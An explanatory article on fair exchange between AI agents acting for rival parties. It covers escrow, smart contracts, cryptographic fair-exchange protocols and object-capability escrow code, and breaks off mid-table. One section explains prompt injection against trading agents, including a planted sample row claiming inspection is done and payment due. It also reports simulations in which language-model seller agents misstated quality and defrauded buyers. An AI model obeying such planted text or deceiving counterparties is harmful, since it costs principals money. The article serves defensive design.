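# How AI agents serving rival principals can transact safely without trusting each other

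## What can go wrong when agents for rival parties trade?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that plans and carries out a task over many steps, such as searching, writing messages, running code and making payments. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. In a trade, each agent faces a counterparty, meaning the other agent and its principal. The two principals have opposed interests in the price, and often in the quality of the goods. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agentic commerce, defines an autonomous financial agent as one that holds money or some means of paying, plans and executes transactions on its own, needs no human approval for each one, and deals with outside systems, including other agents.

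Trade of this sort is recent. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for an online service while requesting it. The agent asks for a resource, the server replies with a demand for payment, and the agent signs a transfer of stablecoins (digital tokens pegged to a currency such as the dollar). An intermediary called a facilitator then submits the transfer to a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reports that one blockchain, Base, had carried about 1,500 x402 payments by the middle of 2025 and over 138 million by the third quarter of 2026. More than 87% were for less than ten cents. Consumers have since joined the developers, which Roberts (2026), in *AI agents are shopping like never before*, attributes to personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's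 Dots. Roberts also expects agents to haggle over whether a piece of data should cost 50 or 75 cents.

Payment counts overstate how much trade takes place between strangers. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million. In 21% of them, the money went from a wallet to itself or around a closed loop, and another 64% stayed within a cluster of linked wallets. The value that reached independent parties could be anywhere from $188,000 to $20.3 million.

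### A dataset for $1,000

Suppose a dataset is worth $1,400 to one firm, and another firm can supply it at a cost of $600. Their agents agree on a price of $1,000. If the seller delivers and the buyer pays, each firm gains $400, but one of them has to go first.

| What happens | Buyer's principal | Seller's principal |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides perform | +$400 | +$400 |
| Buyer pays first, seller sends nothing | −$1,000 | +$1,000 |
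| Seller delivers first, buyer does not pay | +$1,400 | −$600 |
| No trade | $0 | $0 |

Whoever moves second does better by cheating, at least if the two never meet again. If the buyer pays first, the seller makes $1,000 instead of $400 by sending nothing. If the seller sends the data first, the buyer makes $1,400 instead of $400 by not paying. Sending the data back would not undo the harm, since the buyer can keep a copy.

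A careful agent will allow for the risk that the other side defaults. If the buyer's agent pays first and puts the chance of delivery at *p*, its principal's expected gain is 1,400*p* − 1,000 dollars, which is positive only when *p* is above about 71%. A seller's agent that delivers first must think the chance of payment is above 60%. When neither agent can be that confident about a stranger, the trade does not happen, and the two firms miss out on a combined gain of $800.

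### Reputation, courts and human review

Human traders get past this problem mostly because cheating has consequences later. A cheat loses customers, ends up in court, or never gets the order because a suspicious manager refuses to sign it.

Reputation is the support that builders of agent markets have tried hardest to reproduce. ERC-8004, a standard for public registries on Ethereum and similar blockchains, gives each agent an identity and lets its customers post ratings. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 registered agent identities by October 2026. The ratings are worth little so far. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the registries on three blockchains up to May 2026 and flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers as likely Sybils, which are fake identities run in coordinated groups. That range may be too high, because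 the test relies on reviewers' wallets having the same initial source of funds, and Ling and colleagues point out that legitimate platforms also fund many agents from one treasury. The cost of faking a rating does not depend on that test, and its median was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and under half a cent on the other two chains.

Sellers are also harder to punish when new identities are easy to create. A seller with a bad reputation can register under a new name, or run several identities at once, as the deceptive principal does in the simulated market of *Agent Bazaar* (2026), where each false seller has its own reputation and writing style. Even an accurate record can mislead, because, as Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero note in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), an agent can build a good one by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks. Reputation also restrains a seller only while it has future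 sales to protect.

Zhang and colleagues propose to limit the damage by replacing the score with a budget. In AgentValve, each agent extends a finite amount of trust, measured in money, to certain others, and a payment goes through only along chains of these links that have enough unused room. A fraudster can create thousands of identities that vouch for one another without limit, but honest buyers' money can reach them only through links from honest agents. If two such links have room for $10 each, honest buyers can have at most $20 at risk, however many fake identities the fraudster creates. The bound held in tests with up to 10,000 of them. However, the budget only caps losses, and it makes trade harder for newcomers. Buying the $1,000 dataset requires $1,000 of room between buyer and seller, which strangers rarely have. The network also has to start from a set of agents that everyone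 assumes to be honest.

Courts are also poorly suited to these deals. Xu (2026) argues in *The Agent Economy* that nobody can shame, imprison or meaningfully fine an agent, which leaves program code as the only means of enforcement. This goes too far when a known firm is behind the agent, since a court can act against the firm. But anyone who generates a pair of cryptographic keys can trade on a public blockchain, so a buyer may never learn who the counterparty's principal was. Even if the buyer could find out, a lawsuit over a ten-cent purchase would cost far more than it could recover.

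Human approval works for a few large purchases but not for many small ones. Developers typically give an agent an allowance and let it spend without asking. According to Grigera Naón, the typical new wallet in late 2025 made no payment until 73 days after its first deposit, but by the third quarter of 2026 the median wait was only 18 minutes. Tomašev and colleagues add that people become a bottleneck and a poor safeguard when they must check long records of an agent's reasoning. A manager could approve the $1,000 dataset, but might not be able to tell good data from bad by looking at a price and a file name. Once a blockchain payment is final, nobody can reverse it.

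### Escrow and smart contracts

The traditional solution to the problem of who goes first is a trusted third party, whom both sides expect to follow the agreed rules. In escrow, the buyer deposits the $1,000 with this third party. Once the seller sees the deposit, it delivers the data. The third party releases the money to the seller, or refunds the buyer if the data has not arrived by the deadline. Neither side has to rely on the other's word, but both have to rely on the third party, who might steal the deposit, go bankrupt or favour one of them. Escrow is also only worthwhile if the fee is small relative to the trade.

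A smart contract, a program that carries out the terms of an agreement on a blockchain or elsewhere, can take over the job. In Xu's example, one agent hires another to perform a computation. The hiring agent pays into the contract, the working agent submits a cryptographic proof that it did the computation, and the contract checks the proof and releases the money. The agents don't need to trust each other, but they do need to trust the code and the blockchain that runs it.

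The example works because a program can check the proof, but no program can check a dataset's accuracy and freshness in the same way. Some designs therefore add an evaluator, which is a person, program or AI model named in the contract to decide whether the seller delivered what it promised. ERC-8183, a standard proposed in March 2026, gives every job a client, a provider and an evaluator. Its designers justified it by pointing to more than $3 million of trade between agents on one platform without escrow or verification, a figure that Mao and colleagues describe as unaudited.

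### Five ways to lose

Escrow guards against only some of the losses that can arise in a trade. The counterparty may fail to deliver, or may deliver something other than what it promised. The terms may have been bad from the start. Someone may subvert the contract's code or the machine that hosts it, or manipulate the principal's own agent through what the agent reads.

Non-delivery, the danger in the table above, threatens sellers as much as buyers. According to *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026), a security analysis of x402, a seller should hand over a resource only after payment to the right merchant is confirmed, and begin costly work only once the payment is confirmed or locked. Sellers in a hurry skip these precautions. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) describes tests with more than 25,000 payment requests in which payment and service did not always match, in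 some cases even with an honest facilitator. If a server releases the data before the transfer is final, the transfer can still fail, which in the running example costs the seller's principal $600.

A delivery can also arrive on time and be worth very little. Suppose the seller's file is full of duplicates, cost $50 to put together and is worth $100 to the buyer. An escrow program that checks only that a file arrived pays out, so the buyer's principal loses $900 and the seller's principal makes $950 instead of $400. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with this kind of hidden quality, using GPT-4o for both buyers and sellers. Sellers misstated quality when ratings were the only check on them. They did so less when they could back a claim with a stake, which the buyer could win by challenging a false description. For the dataset,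 the stake would have to exceed $550 to make cheating unprofitable, assuming the buyer notices and proves every fraud.

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, studied a harder case, in which the seller also knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. Each buyer was equally likely to have a big or a small problem. A cheap treatment fixed only small problems, and an expensive one fixed both. When GPT-5.1 agents met only once, trade mostly broke down unless a rule obliged sellers to solve the problem or the experimenters had told sellers to care about total welfare. Over 16 rounds, low prices drew buyers back, but sellers kept defrauding them, and letting buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds had small and inconsistent effects. Buyers looked at price levels and ignored the sellers' margins. They could have worked out from the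 prices and costs when a seller earned more on the expensive treatment and so had a reason to sell it to everyone. Since both studies used the same model for buyers and sellers, they probably understate what a more capable seller could do.

Bad terms can cause a loss even when neither side breaches the agreement. Any price between $600 and $1,400 leaves both principals better off than no trade, but at $1,350 the buyer's principal keeps only $50 of the $800 gain. If its agent is talked up to $1,500, the principal loses $100. Mao and colleagues warn that language models may be vulnerable to persuasion, misleading framing and anchoring, in which an opening number influences later offers. A seller's agent could also win a deadline too short for inspection, or a definition of "complete" that the file full of duplicates would meet, and escrow would then enforce those terms.

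Someone who finds a flaw in the contract's code may be able to take the $1,000 without the program detecting any cheating. So may anyone who controls the host, the machine or service that runs the code, or who can bribe the evaluator. Flaws are common enough to worry about. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* audited three open-source software kits and four live services and found 11 vulnerabilities. Mao and colleagues cite a flaw in the launch system of Virtuals, a platform for AI agents, that could have affected every agent launched through it.

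The last danger is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that a language model will read during its task, so that the model follows them as though they came from its principal. It works because the model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Mao and colleagues describe three routes into a trading agent: news and market data, the names and descriptions attached to contracts and tokens on a blockchain, and messages from other agents. A trading agent can hardly close the last route, since it must read the counterparty's messages to negotiate. The seller of the dataset might offer a free sample and use one row to tell any agent reading it that inspection is complete and payment is due. If the agent stores that text in its memory, the instruction may influence later purchases too. An agent can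 also be manipulated more subtly, without any instructions. In tests reported in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, doctored descriptions of sellers skewed which one an agent picked.

A blockchain does not help here, because it treats a manipulated agent's signature as valid. Filtering the input helps somewhat but can remove real information. In an example from Mao and colleagues, a filter might discard a headline about a market crash. They consider it more important to keep the payment keys away from the language model and have separate software check each payment against fixed limits. With a limit of $1,000 per purchase, an injected instruction cannot make the agent empty the wallet in one payment, but it can still make the agent spend $1,000 on a worthless file.

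### Two tests for any arrangement

Two questions help judge any arrangement meant to prevent these losses. First, what must each side still trust? It may be a person, a piece of code, a chip or a network of computers. Second, what does a more capable counterparty gain? A counterparty is more capable if it is better at reasoning, negotiating, writing code or finding software flaws, or if it has more computing power.

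If the $1,000 for the dataset is held in a smart contract and an evaluator judges the data, both sides must trust the code, the blockchain and the evaluator. If all three are sound, a seller's agent that sends nothing gets nothing, however capable it is. But a capable agent can still push the price towards $1,400, draft a specification that poor data satisfies, look for a flaw in the code, or write a sample file that misleads the buyer's agent. An arrangement can also do well on one of the two tests and badly on the other. A human escrow agent requires a great deal of trust but leaves no contract code to attack, while a public smart contract requires no trust in any one person but lets anyone search it for mistakes that its developers missed.

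## Can two parties swap fairly with no third party?

Escrow avoids the problem of who goes first by adding someone else to trust. Since about 1980, cryptographers have looked for protocols (fixed rules for who sends which message and when) that would let two parties trade safely on their own. They call the goal fair exchange, which means that either both sides end up with what the other promised or neither does.

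*Fair Exchange*, by Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, sets three requirements for a fair swap. If both sides follow the protocol, want the trade and supply items that match their descriptions, the swap must go through. A side that follows the protocol must eventually finish, in either success or an abort. An honest side must not lose anything of value if the other cheats.

The second requirement is easy to overlook. Torabi Dashti and Mauw's survey *Fair Exchange* gives the example of a property seller who signs a letter stating that the buyer will own the property, and owe the price, as soon as the buyer signs too. Neither side can get something for nothing, but the buyer can wait months before signing, and meanwhile the seller cannot safely sell to anyone else.

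### Someone has to send the last useful message

In 1980 Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi argued that two parties cannot achieve fair exchange without a third party, and Michael Rabin independently reached the same conclusion. Suppose the seller has already sent the $1,000 dataset in encrypted form, so the agents only have to swap the key for a signed payment order.

1. At the start, neither agent can work out the other's item. At the end of a successful run, both can.
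2. Each message informs only the agent that receives it, so one agent must have enough information before the other does. Say the buyer's agent can work out the key after message 7, while the seller's agent still needs message 8 to obtain the payment order.
3. The buyer's agent has no reason to send message 8. It stops, keeps the dataset and pays nothing.

Adding more messages only moves the point at which one side can stop. Having both sides send at the same moment does not help either, because a cheat can receive the other side's last message and send nothing.

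The argument assumes that there are only two parties and that neither can count on the other to follow the rules, since either may stop or send false messages. Torabi Dashti and Mauw point out that the result holds even on a reliable network, where every message arrives within a known time.

A separate 1999 proof by Pagnia and Gärtner assumes that nobody cheats, but that either computer may crash and messages may take any length of time. An agent waiting for a reply then cannot tell a crashed counterparty from a slow one. If it gives up, the other side may already have completed the trade, and if it keeps waiting, it may wait forever. Pagnia and Gärtner showed that a protocol for fair exchange could also solve consensus, the problem of getting several computers to agree on one value. Earlier work had proved consensus impossible under these conditions, so fair exchange is impossible too. *Fair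 exchange is incomparable to consensus* (Orzan and Torabi Dashti, 2008) shows that neither problem is simply harder than the other, because some tools for detecting crashes make only fair exchange solvable and others make only consensus solvable.

According to Torabi Dashti and Mauw, fair exchange is possible in a larger network if all members can reach each other in good time and fewer than a third of them cheat. Two parties can't meet the second condition if either one cheats, because one cheat is half the group.

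### Releasing secrets bit by bit

Even and Yacobi's argument doesn't cover every protocol, because it assumes that an item arrives all at once. *A Randomized Protocol for Signing Contracts* (Even, Goldreich and Lempel, 1985) describes the argument as covering protocols with one decisive message. Before that message, the recipient cannot compute a single bit of the other's signature, and after it, the recipient can compute the whole signature. The protocol in that paper has no such message. The two sides take turns revealing their secrets one bit at a time, and if one of them stops early, both can find the missing bits by trial and error. Manuel Blum independently proposed a similar scheme, which relied on several assumptions from number theory, one of which others had disproved by 1985.

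The protocol also has to stop either side from sending false bits. Each side creates pairs of secret keys and signs a declaration that it is committed to the contract if the other side can present both keys of any one pair. Each side then uses a technique called oblivious transfer to receive one key from each of the other's pairs, without the other learning which. Both sides then reveal all their keys bit by bit. To keep the other side from completing any pair, a cheat must send false bits for one key in every pair. For each pair, there is a one-in-two chance that the other side already holds that key and notices the false bits. With 20 pairs, the chance of going undetected is below one in a million.

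A side that stops early is at most one bit ahead, so the other side needs about twice as long to find the remaining bits. This holds only if both sides have roughly the same computing power, which Even and colleagues explicitly assume.

Suppose the seller's agent holds a 128-bit key to the dataset, the buyer's agent holds a 128-bit key to the signed payment order, and they exchange the keys one bit at a time. The buyer's agent can test a billion keys a second, and the seller's agent can test a trillion. The seller's agent stops when it lacks 55 bits of the payment key and the buyer's agent lacks 56 bits of the dataset key. The seller's agent can try all 2⁵⁵ possibilities in about ten hours. The buyer's agent needs up to 2.3 years to try 2⁵⁶, by which time the data may be worthless. In ten hours, it could have found only about 45 missing bits. Having 1,000 times the computing power therefore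 lets the seller's agent stop about ten bits earlier, because 1,000 is roughly 2¹⁰. A longer key would not help, since only the number of missing bits matters.

Even and colleagues also assume that everyone knows the best way to search for a key, and that no other method is twice as fast. A more capable counterparty that had privately found a faster method could stop early, just as one with better computers could.

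### Puzzles that extra machines cannot speed up

Many machines can share a key search, because each can try a different part of the range. *Timed Commitments*, by Boneh and Naor, replaces the search with a calculation that has to be done in order. The calculation squares a number, keeps the remainder after dividing by a large number N, and repeats this on each result, for 2ᵏ squarings in all. Each squaring needs the previous result, so by the best known method a thousand machines finish no sooner than one. Boneh and Naor suggest a *k* between 30 and 50, which makes the work last a few hours or days. Whoever created N knows its prime factors and can use them to get the result quickly.

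A timed commitment uses this result to hide a message. The sender can reveal the message at any time, and if the sender refuses, the recipient can recover it by doing the squarings. The sender proves in advance, without revealing the message, that the squarings will uncover it.

To sign a contract, each side hides its signature behind a stack of such values, and the two take turns removing them, starting with the one that would take longest to compute. Each removal roughly halves the remaining work, so a side that stops early has about half as much work left as the other, however many machines it has. Keeping the advantage this small takes many rounds. Boneh and Naor proved that if forging a signature takes *W* times as long as signing and checking one, a protocol with *r* rounds gives one side an advantage of at least *W* to the power 1/*r*. They suggest that *W* should be at least 2⁵⁰.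 With that value, ten rounds leave an advantage of at least 32 to 1, and reducing it to 2 to 1 takes at least 50 rounds.

This only partly repairs gradual release. Boneh and Naor assume that both sides' machines run at about the same speed, so a chip that does each squaring 1,000 times faster would restore the old advantage. Anyone who can factor N can skip the work. Even when the protocol works as intended, the honest side may have to compute for days to complete a $1,000 purchase.

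Timed commitments seem better suited to sealed bids, which have to stay secret only until bidding closes. When the winner pays the second-highest bid, a dishonest auctioneer could raise the price by planting several false bids and opening only those just below the winning one. If every bid is a timed commitment, the other participants can force it open. Ambrona, Beunardeau and Toledo, in *Timed Commitments Revisited*, also mention front-running on blockchains, in which someone sees a pending trade and places their own ahead of it.

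### A third party on call

Fairness can also be defined by probability instead of computing effort. *A fair protocol for signing contracts* defines an exchange as fair if, once one party has the second party's signature, the second party is almost certain to get a signature in return. But no protocol can meet this standard without a trusted third party.

In 1997 N. Asokan, Matthias Schunter and Michael Waidner proposed keeping the third party but involving it only when something goes wrong. Cryptographers call such protocols optimistic. For the dataset, a normal run takes four messages:

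1. The buyer's agent sends a commitment to pay. This is a signed payment order, encrypted so that only the third party can open it.
2. The seller's agent sends the encrypted dataset and a similar commitment to hand over the key.
3. The buyer's agent sends the payment order itself.
4. The seller's agent sends the key.

If all four arrive, the third party never hears of the trade. If one is missing, the agent waiting for it has a way out:

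| Missing message | Who is waiting | What that agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to pay | Seller's agent | Walk away |
| Commitment to deliver | Buyer's agent | Ask the third party to abort |
| Payment order | Seller's agent | Ask the third party for recovery |
| Key | Buyer's agent | Ask the third party for recovery |

In an abort, the third party promises never to complete this trade. In a recovery, it opens both commitments and makes the payment order and the key available to both sides. The buyer's agent therefore gains nothing by stopping after message 2, and the seller's agent gains nothing by stopping after message 3.

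The two agents can also make conflicting requests. The buyer's agent may ask to abort while message 2 is still on its way, and the seller's agent may then ask for recovery. The third party acts on the first valid request and gives the same answer to every later request about that trade, so it has to keep records of disputed trades more or less indefinitely.

Earlier optimistic protocols relied on time limits. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner explain in *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures* that a long limit keeps one side waiting, while a short one exposes the other to cheating. In their protocol, either side can end the exchange by contacting the third party, without the other's cooperation.

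The third party still has to be honest, and both sides must be able to reach it eventually. But as long as the encryption holds, extra computing power gives neither side an advantage, so the seller's agent that could search 1,000 times faster no longer gains by stopping early. The third party is also cheaper to run than one that handles every trade, which matters when most purchases cost a few cents.

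Recovery works only if the third party can produce the missing item or cancel the one already handed over. It can produce a missing signature because cryptography lets the recipient check that the encrypted signature is genuine before going ahead. Payments are harder because, as Pagnia and colleagues note, a buyer may already have spent an electronic coin by the time the third party recovers it. A signed transfer from an empty wallet is equally useless. Someone has to lock the money first, which an escrow program can do.

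The dataset is even harder to swap fairly, because the seller may have encrypted rubbish. The third party can then prove who cheated but cannot supply the data. In *Fairness in Electronic Commerce*, Asokan (1998) uses the term "weak fairness" for cases where the honest side ends up with only evidence for a later dispute. That evidence is of little use against an anonymous seller whom no court can find.

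The buyer could give the third party a program to test the data before the third party releases the money. Pagnia and colleagues describe how either side can abuse this. A dishonest buyer can write a test that sends the buyer a copy of the data and then reports a failure. A dishonest seller who sees that the test looks for certain keywords can write a worthless text that contains them all. A seller's agent that is better at reading code would presumably find such weaknesses more often.

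### The promise of future trade

The other common substitute for a third party is the prospect of more business. Suppose the buyer orders a new $1,000 dataset every month, pays first, and leaves for good if the seller ever fails to deliver. Let *q* be the chance, after each trade, that there will be another. An honest seller who gains $400 per trade can expect 400 + 400*q* + 400*q*² + …, or 400/(1 − *q*) dollars. A seller who cheats now gets $1,000 and nothing more. The honest seller does at least as well if *q* is at least 60%. If the seller delivers first, the buyer might cheat instead, and *q* has to be at least about 71%. In a one-off trade *q* is zero, so the prospect of more business gives no protection.

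Splitting the trade into smaller steps reduces what is at risk. If the dataset comes in 100 parts at $10 each, the buyer never risks more than $10 at a time. This works for goods whose parts are useful on their own, but not for a key, because the first half of the bits is worth almost nothing, and a party that can search quickly can then find all the remaining bits at once.

Even a trade split into small steps can fail if both sides know which step is last. Once the buyer has paid for part 100, the seller has no later payments to lose, so it can keep the final $10 and send nothing. A buyer's agent that foresees this will not pay for part 100. Part 99 then becomes the last, and the same reasoning applies to it and to every part before it. Leaving the end uncertain avoids this problem, but an agent that is better at predicting when its counterparty will stop buying can cheat just before then.

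The buyer also has to notice the fraud and leave, which buyers in Erlei and Meub's simulated market often failed to do. The seller must also be unable to return under another name. If buyers treat new sellers like old ones, a seller can cheat every month under a new identity and make $1,000 each time, minus the cost of the identity, instead of $400. Cheating is then more profitable whenever a new identity costs less than $600, and on a public blockchain it costs almost nothing. Buyers can protect themselves by giving newcomers only small orders or requiring an upfront payment, but honest newcomers then face the same restrictions as returning cheats.

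## How can a program hold both sides of a trade?

An escrow program takes control of both items before it releases either, so the buyer cannot spend the money in the meantime. But the items come from two strangers, either of whom may supply a fake. *Distributed Electronic Rights in JavaScript* (Miller, Van Cutsem and Tulloh, 2013) shows how a program can handle this in 42 lines of code, 20 for the money and 22 for the exchange. The program can run on an ordinary server and does not need a blockchain.

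### References that carry permission

Most computer systems decide what a user may do by checking who the user is. Each file has a list of the people who may open it. This works badly between strangers' agents, because a new identity is very easy to create and reveals little about its owner. Miller and colleagues add that such lists become hard to maintain as the number of users and kinds of use grows.

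Their alternative, the object-capability, works more like a key. In programming, an object bundles data with the operations that other programs may request on it. A bank account could be an object that holds a balance and offers two operations, reporting the balance and accepting a deposit. An object-capability is an unforgeable reference to an object. Holding the reference is itself the permission to use the object, so the system doesn't check who the holder is. A program with a reference to the account can request a deposit, but it cannot rewrite the balance directly.

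Van Cutsem (2024), in *Capability-based financial instruments*, lists three ways a program can get a reference to an object. It can create the object, receive the reference from a program that already has it, or start out with the reference because the program's creator supplied it. If none of these applies, the program cannot affect the object. Tracing the references an untrusted program holds or could obtain is therefore enough to find out what damage it could do.

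Van Cutsem gives the example of a shared log in which Alice should only write and Bob should only read. The log's owner gives Alice a reference to the writing operation and Bob a reference to the reading operation, and neither needs an account or a password. In ordinary JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, Bob can still tamper with the reading operation itself. Hardened JavaScript, a restricted version of the language, freezes shared objects so nobody can alter them. Every program in it also starts with no access to the outside world and gets only the access that someone explicitly grants.

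On a single computer, the programming language can make references impossible to forge. Across the internet, Miller and colleagues use web addresses that are too hard to guess. Their sample address ends in 13 random characters. If each can be any of 32 letters and digits, there are 2⁶⁵ possible endings, and trying them all at a million per second would take more than a million years. Faster computers hardly help, because every guess must go to the server that holds the object.

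Anyone who learns the address can use it. An AI agent that keeps the address in the text it works with might reveal it if a counterparty plants the right instruction. A principal can limit the loss by giving the agent only addresses that control small sums.

### Being handed a purse is not being paid

Miller and colleagues represent money as balances in objects called purses, which an issuer such as a bank keeps on its own computer. Suppose Alice wants to buy something from Bob for $10. They do not trust each other, and the bank trusts neither of them. Both trust the bank, but only with their money. Each has a reference to a main purse at the bank.

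A bare reference would make poor money. Alice can give Bob a copy and go on using her own, whereas Bob wants $10 that nobody else can spend. Bob also cannot look inside an object to see what it is. A payment therefore takes four steps:

1. Alice has the bank create a new, empty purse and moves $10 into it from her main purse.
2. She sends Bob a reference to this payment purse, along with her order.
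3. Bob asks the bank to move $10 from the payment purse into his main purse.
4. Once the bank confirms the deposit, Bob hands over the goods.

After step 2, Bob still has not been paid. The object Alice sent might not be a purse, or it might be a purse that belongs to another bank, holds another currency or contains only $3. Even if it is a genuine purse with $10 in it, Alice still has a reference to it and could empty it a moment later. Bob does not have to investigate any of this, because the deposit in step 3 settles it.

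The bank keeps a private table of every purse it has issued in each currency. When Bob requests the deposit, the bank's program looks for the payment purse in the table and rejects a fake because it isn't listed. The program also checks that the purse holds enough money. It changes the two balances only after every check has passed, so a failed deposit leaves both unchanged. A successful deposit gives Bob money that Alice can no longer spend.

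Anyone with a reference to a purse can draw on it, so Alice sends Bob a purse containing exactly the price, $10. If Bob cheats, she loses only that amount. A principal can likewise give an agent a purse with $10 to spend without giving it access to the main purse.

The method protects Bob but not Alice, who has paid first and must hope that he delivers.

### Swapping $10 for seven shares

In the escrow exchange, Alice wants to buy seven of Bob's shares for $10, and neither will go first. A second issuer keeps the shares in purses, using the same code as the bank. The escrow program runs on a computer that Alice and Bob both trust, and it starts with no information about either issuer.

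Each trader gives the program a purse to take from, a purse to deliver into, the amount the trader wants to receive, and a way to cancel. Alice puts exactly $10 into her paying purse and asks for seven shares. Bob puts in seven shares and asks for $10. The program tries to take from each trader whatever the other has asked for. If Bob asks for $12 instead, the transfer fails because Alice's purse holds only $10.

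The trade then has two phases:

1. The program creates an escrow purse at each issuer. It tries to move Alice's $10 into one and Bob's seven shares into the other.
2. It makes a single decision for the whole trade. If both transfers have succeeded, it delivers the dollars to Bob and the shares to Alice. If either has failed, or if a trader cancels first, it refunds whatever it holds.

Databases use the same technique, called two-phase commit, to make sure linked changes either all happen or all fail. Miller and colleagues added the option to cancel.

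| What happens | Decision | Alice ends up with | Bob ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both transfers into escrow succeed | Deliver | 7 shares | $10 |
| Alice's purse holds only $8 | Refund | $8 | 7 shares |
| The share issuer does not respond, and Alice cancels | Refund | $10 | 7 shares |
| Alice cancels after both transfers have succeeded | Deliver | 7 shares | $10 |

Either trader can cancel, so neither has to wait indefinitely the way the property seller did in the previous section's example. Once Alice cancels, she soon gets either her money back or the shares, provided that the computers and the network are working. Miller and colleagues planned for each computer to save its state after every step, so that a crash would delay a trade without losing anyone's assets. The software to do this for JavaScript did not yet exist when they published.

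### A fake purse and a false cancellation

A simpler version of the program would be open to at least two attacks. One exploits how the escrow purse is created. The program needs a new purse at the bank but has no direct access to the bank, so it can get one only through the purses that Alice and Bob have supplied. If it uses Alice's purse, that purse might be a fake that creates another fake, which falsely reports receiving $10. The program would then deliver Bob's shares without payment. If it uses Bob's purse, Bob could supply a fake that steals Alice's $10 during the first phase.

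The defence depends on the issuer giving all genuine purses for one currency at one bank the same operation for creating new purses. The escrow program requests this operation from both traders' purses and checks that they return the same object. If they do, it uses the operation to create the escrow purse; otherwise, the trade fails. The program can't determine whether Alice lied, Bob lied or they meant different currencies, but it doesn't need to, because the trade fails in every case.

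Alice could try to get around the check. If she also owns a genuine purse, she can copy the real operation from it and have her fake purse present that copy. The two answers then match, but the resulting escrow purse is genuine. When the program tries to move $10 into it from the fake purse, the bank doesn't find the fake purse in its table, and Bob gets his shares back.

The check does not show that the money is worth anything. If Alice and Bob agreed to trade in a currency that one of them had just invented, the program would still carry out the trade. Miller and colleagues consider this unavoidable, since the program only needs an escrow purse that both traders accept.

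The other attack uses the cancellation. The code represents a cancellation as a promise, a placeholder for a later answer that can report either success or failure. The escrow program acts on whichever comes first of the combined result of the two transfers, a cancellation from Alice or a cancellation from Bob. It delivers on success and refunds on failure. Alice could therefore send "success" through her cancellation, and if the program accepted it before her $10 had reached escrow, she might get Bob's shares without paying. Two lines of code prevent this by turning any answer from a cancellation into a failure, so traders can use cancellations only to stop the trade.

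Both attacks exploit assumptions that a programmer might never question, namely that a purse is really a purse and that a cancellation only cancels. A counterparty that reads code better is more likely to notice such assumptions, and would probably find more of them in a long contract written for a single deal than in a 22-line exchange that specialists have studied for years.

### The contract host

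A specialist could run the share exchange as a service, since many traders could use the same code. But two firms might want a contract of their own, such as a dataset with monthly updates and a partial refund for each late one. They are unlikely to find a trusted company that specialises in running that particular contract. Miller and colleagues therefore propose a contract host, a machine that runs whatever code the parties have agreed on. The parties have to agree on four things:

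- the issuers of the money and other assets involved
- the source code of the contract
- who plays which side
- a third party that they trust to run the code honestly

Starting the contract is the delicate part, because one side has to submit the code and the other has to be sure of joining the right contract. Bob might show Alice the fair exchange but submit a version that sends him both the money and the shares. He might also submit the right code and give Alice the wrong side of it, so that in a loan she would become the lender when she expected to borrow. The host prevents both tricks as follows:

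1. Bob sends the code to the host, which returns one unforgeable token for each side.
2. Bob sends Alice her token, a copy of the code, the side she is to play and a reference to the host.
3. Alice reads the code. If she accepts it, she sends the host the token, her copy of the code, the side she expects to play and her purses.
4. The host compares her copy and her side with what Bob submitted. If either differs, it refuses, and her purses never reach the contract.
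5. If both match, the host cancels the token so that nobody can use it again. It starts the contract once every side has joined.

Alice relies on the host to make the comparison, so she does not have to take Bob's word for anything. The host also runs each contract in isolation, with access only to what the parties supply and a few harmless tools. A malicious contract can misuse the purses its own parties put into it, but it cannot reach the host's other contracts.

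The comparison proves that Alice has joined the contract she read, but not that she understood it. Miller and colleagues chose JavaScript partly so that non-experts could write contracts that other non-experts would understand. An AI agent can read a contract in seconds, but if Bob's agent is better at writing code than Alice's is at checking it, Bob's agent could include a harmful clause that Alice's overlooks, and the host would enforce it.

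Miller and colleagues examined only misbehaviour by Alice and Bob. They assumed that the two issuers and the escrow program run the published code honestly, and noted that a full analysis should consider every combination of dishonest parties. Without that assumption, a dishonest host could keep both the $10 and the shares once they were in escrow, and a dishonest bank could create dollars for a friend. Running the host on a blockchain spreads the trust placed in it over many computers, but the traders must still trust the issuers.

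People also had little practical experience with the design. In Miller's *New paper* (2013), a mailing-list discussion of the work, one participant said that hardly anyone was writing object-capability programs for detailed dealings between parties who suspect each other.

### What a successful swap proves

*Swapsies on the Internet* (Drossopoulou, Noble and Miller, 2015) tries to state exactly what the escrow guarantees. It analyses a simplified version that takes one step at a time, runs over a network without errors, and has no option to cancel.

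No test can show outright that a purse is genuine. Asking the purse doesn't help, because a fake one would also return "yes". A deposit gives better evidence. If a genuine purse accepts a deposit from a second purse, even of $0, the second must be genuine too. If each of two purses accepts a deposit from the other, either both are genuine or both are fake.

The simplified escrow uses such deposits instead of comparing the operations that create purses. It creates an escrow purse from the seller's money purse and then attempts three deposits of $0:

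1. from the seller's purse into the escrow purse
2. from the escrow purse into the buyer's purse
3. from the buyer's purse into the escrow purse

The order protects the buyer. Without these tests, a seller with a fake purse could make the program create a fake escrow purse, which could take all the money in the buyer's purse and still report that the deposit had failed. The tests prevent this because the buyer's genuine purse rejects the deposit in step 2, which stops the trade before the fake escrow purse can access the buyer's money. The program runs the same tests on the purses for the goods, and only then moves the real amounts.

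Drossopoulou and colleagues distinguish four outcomes, depending on what the escrow reports and whether the traders' four purses are all genuine:

| Escrow reports | All four purses genuine? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
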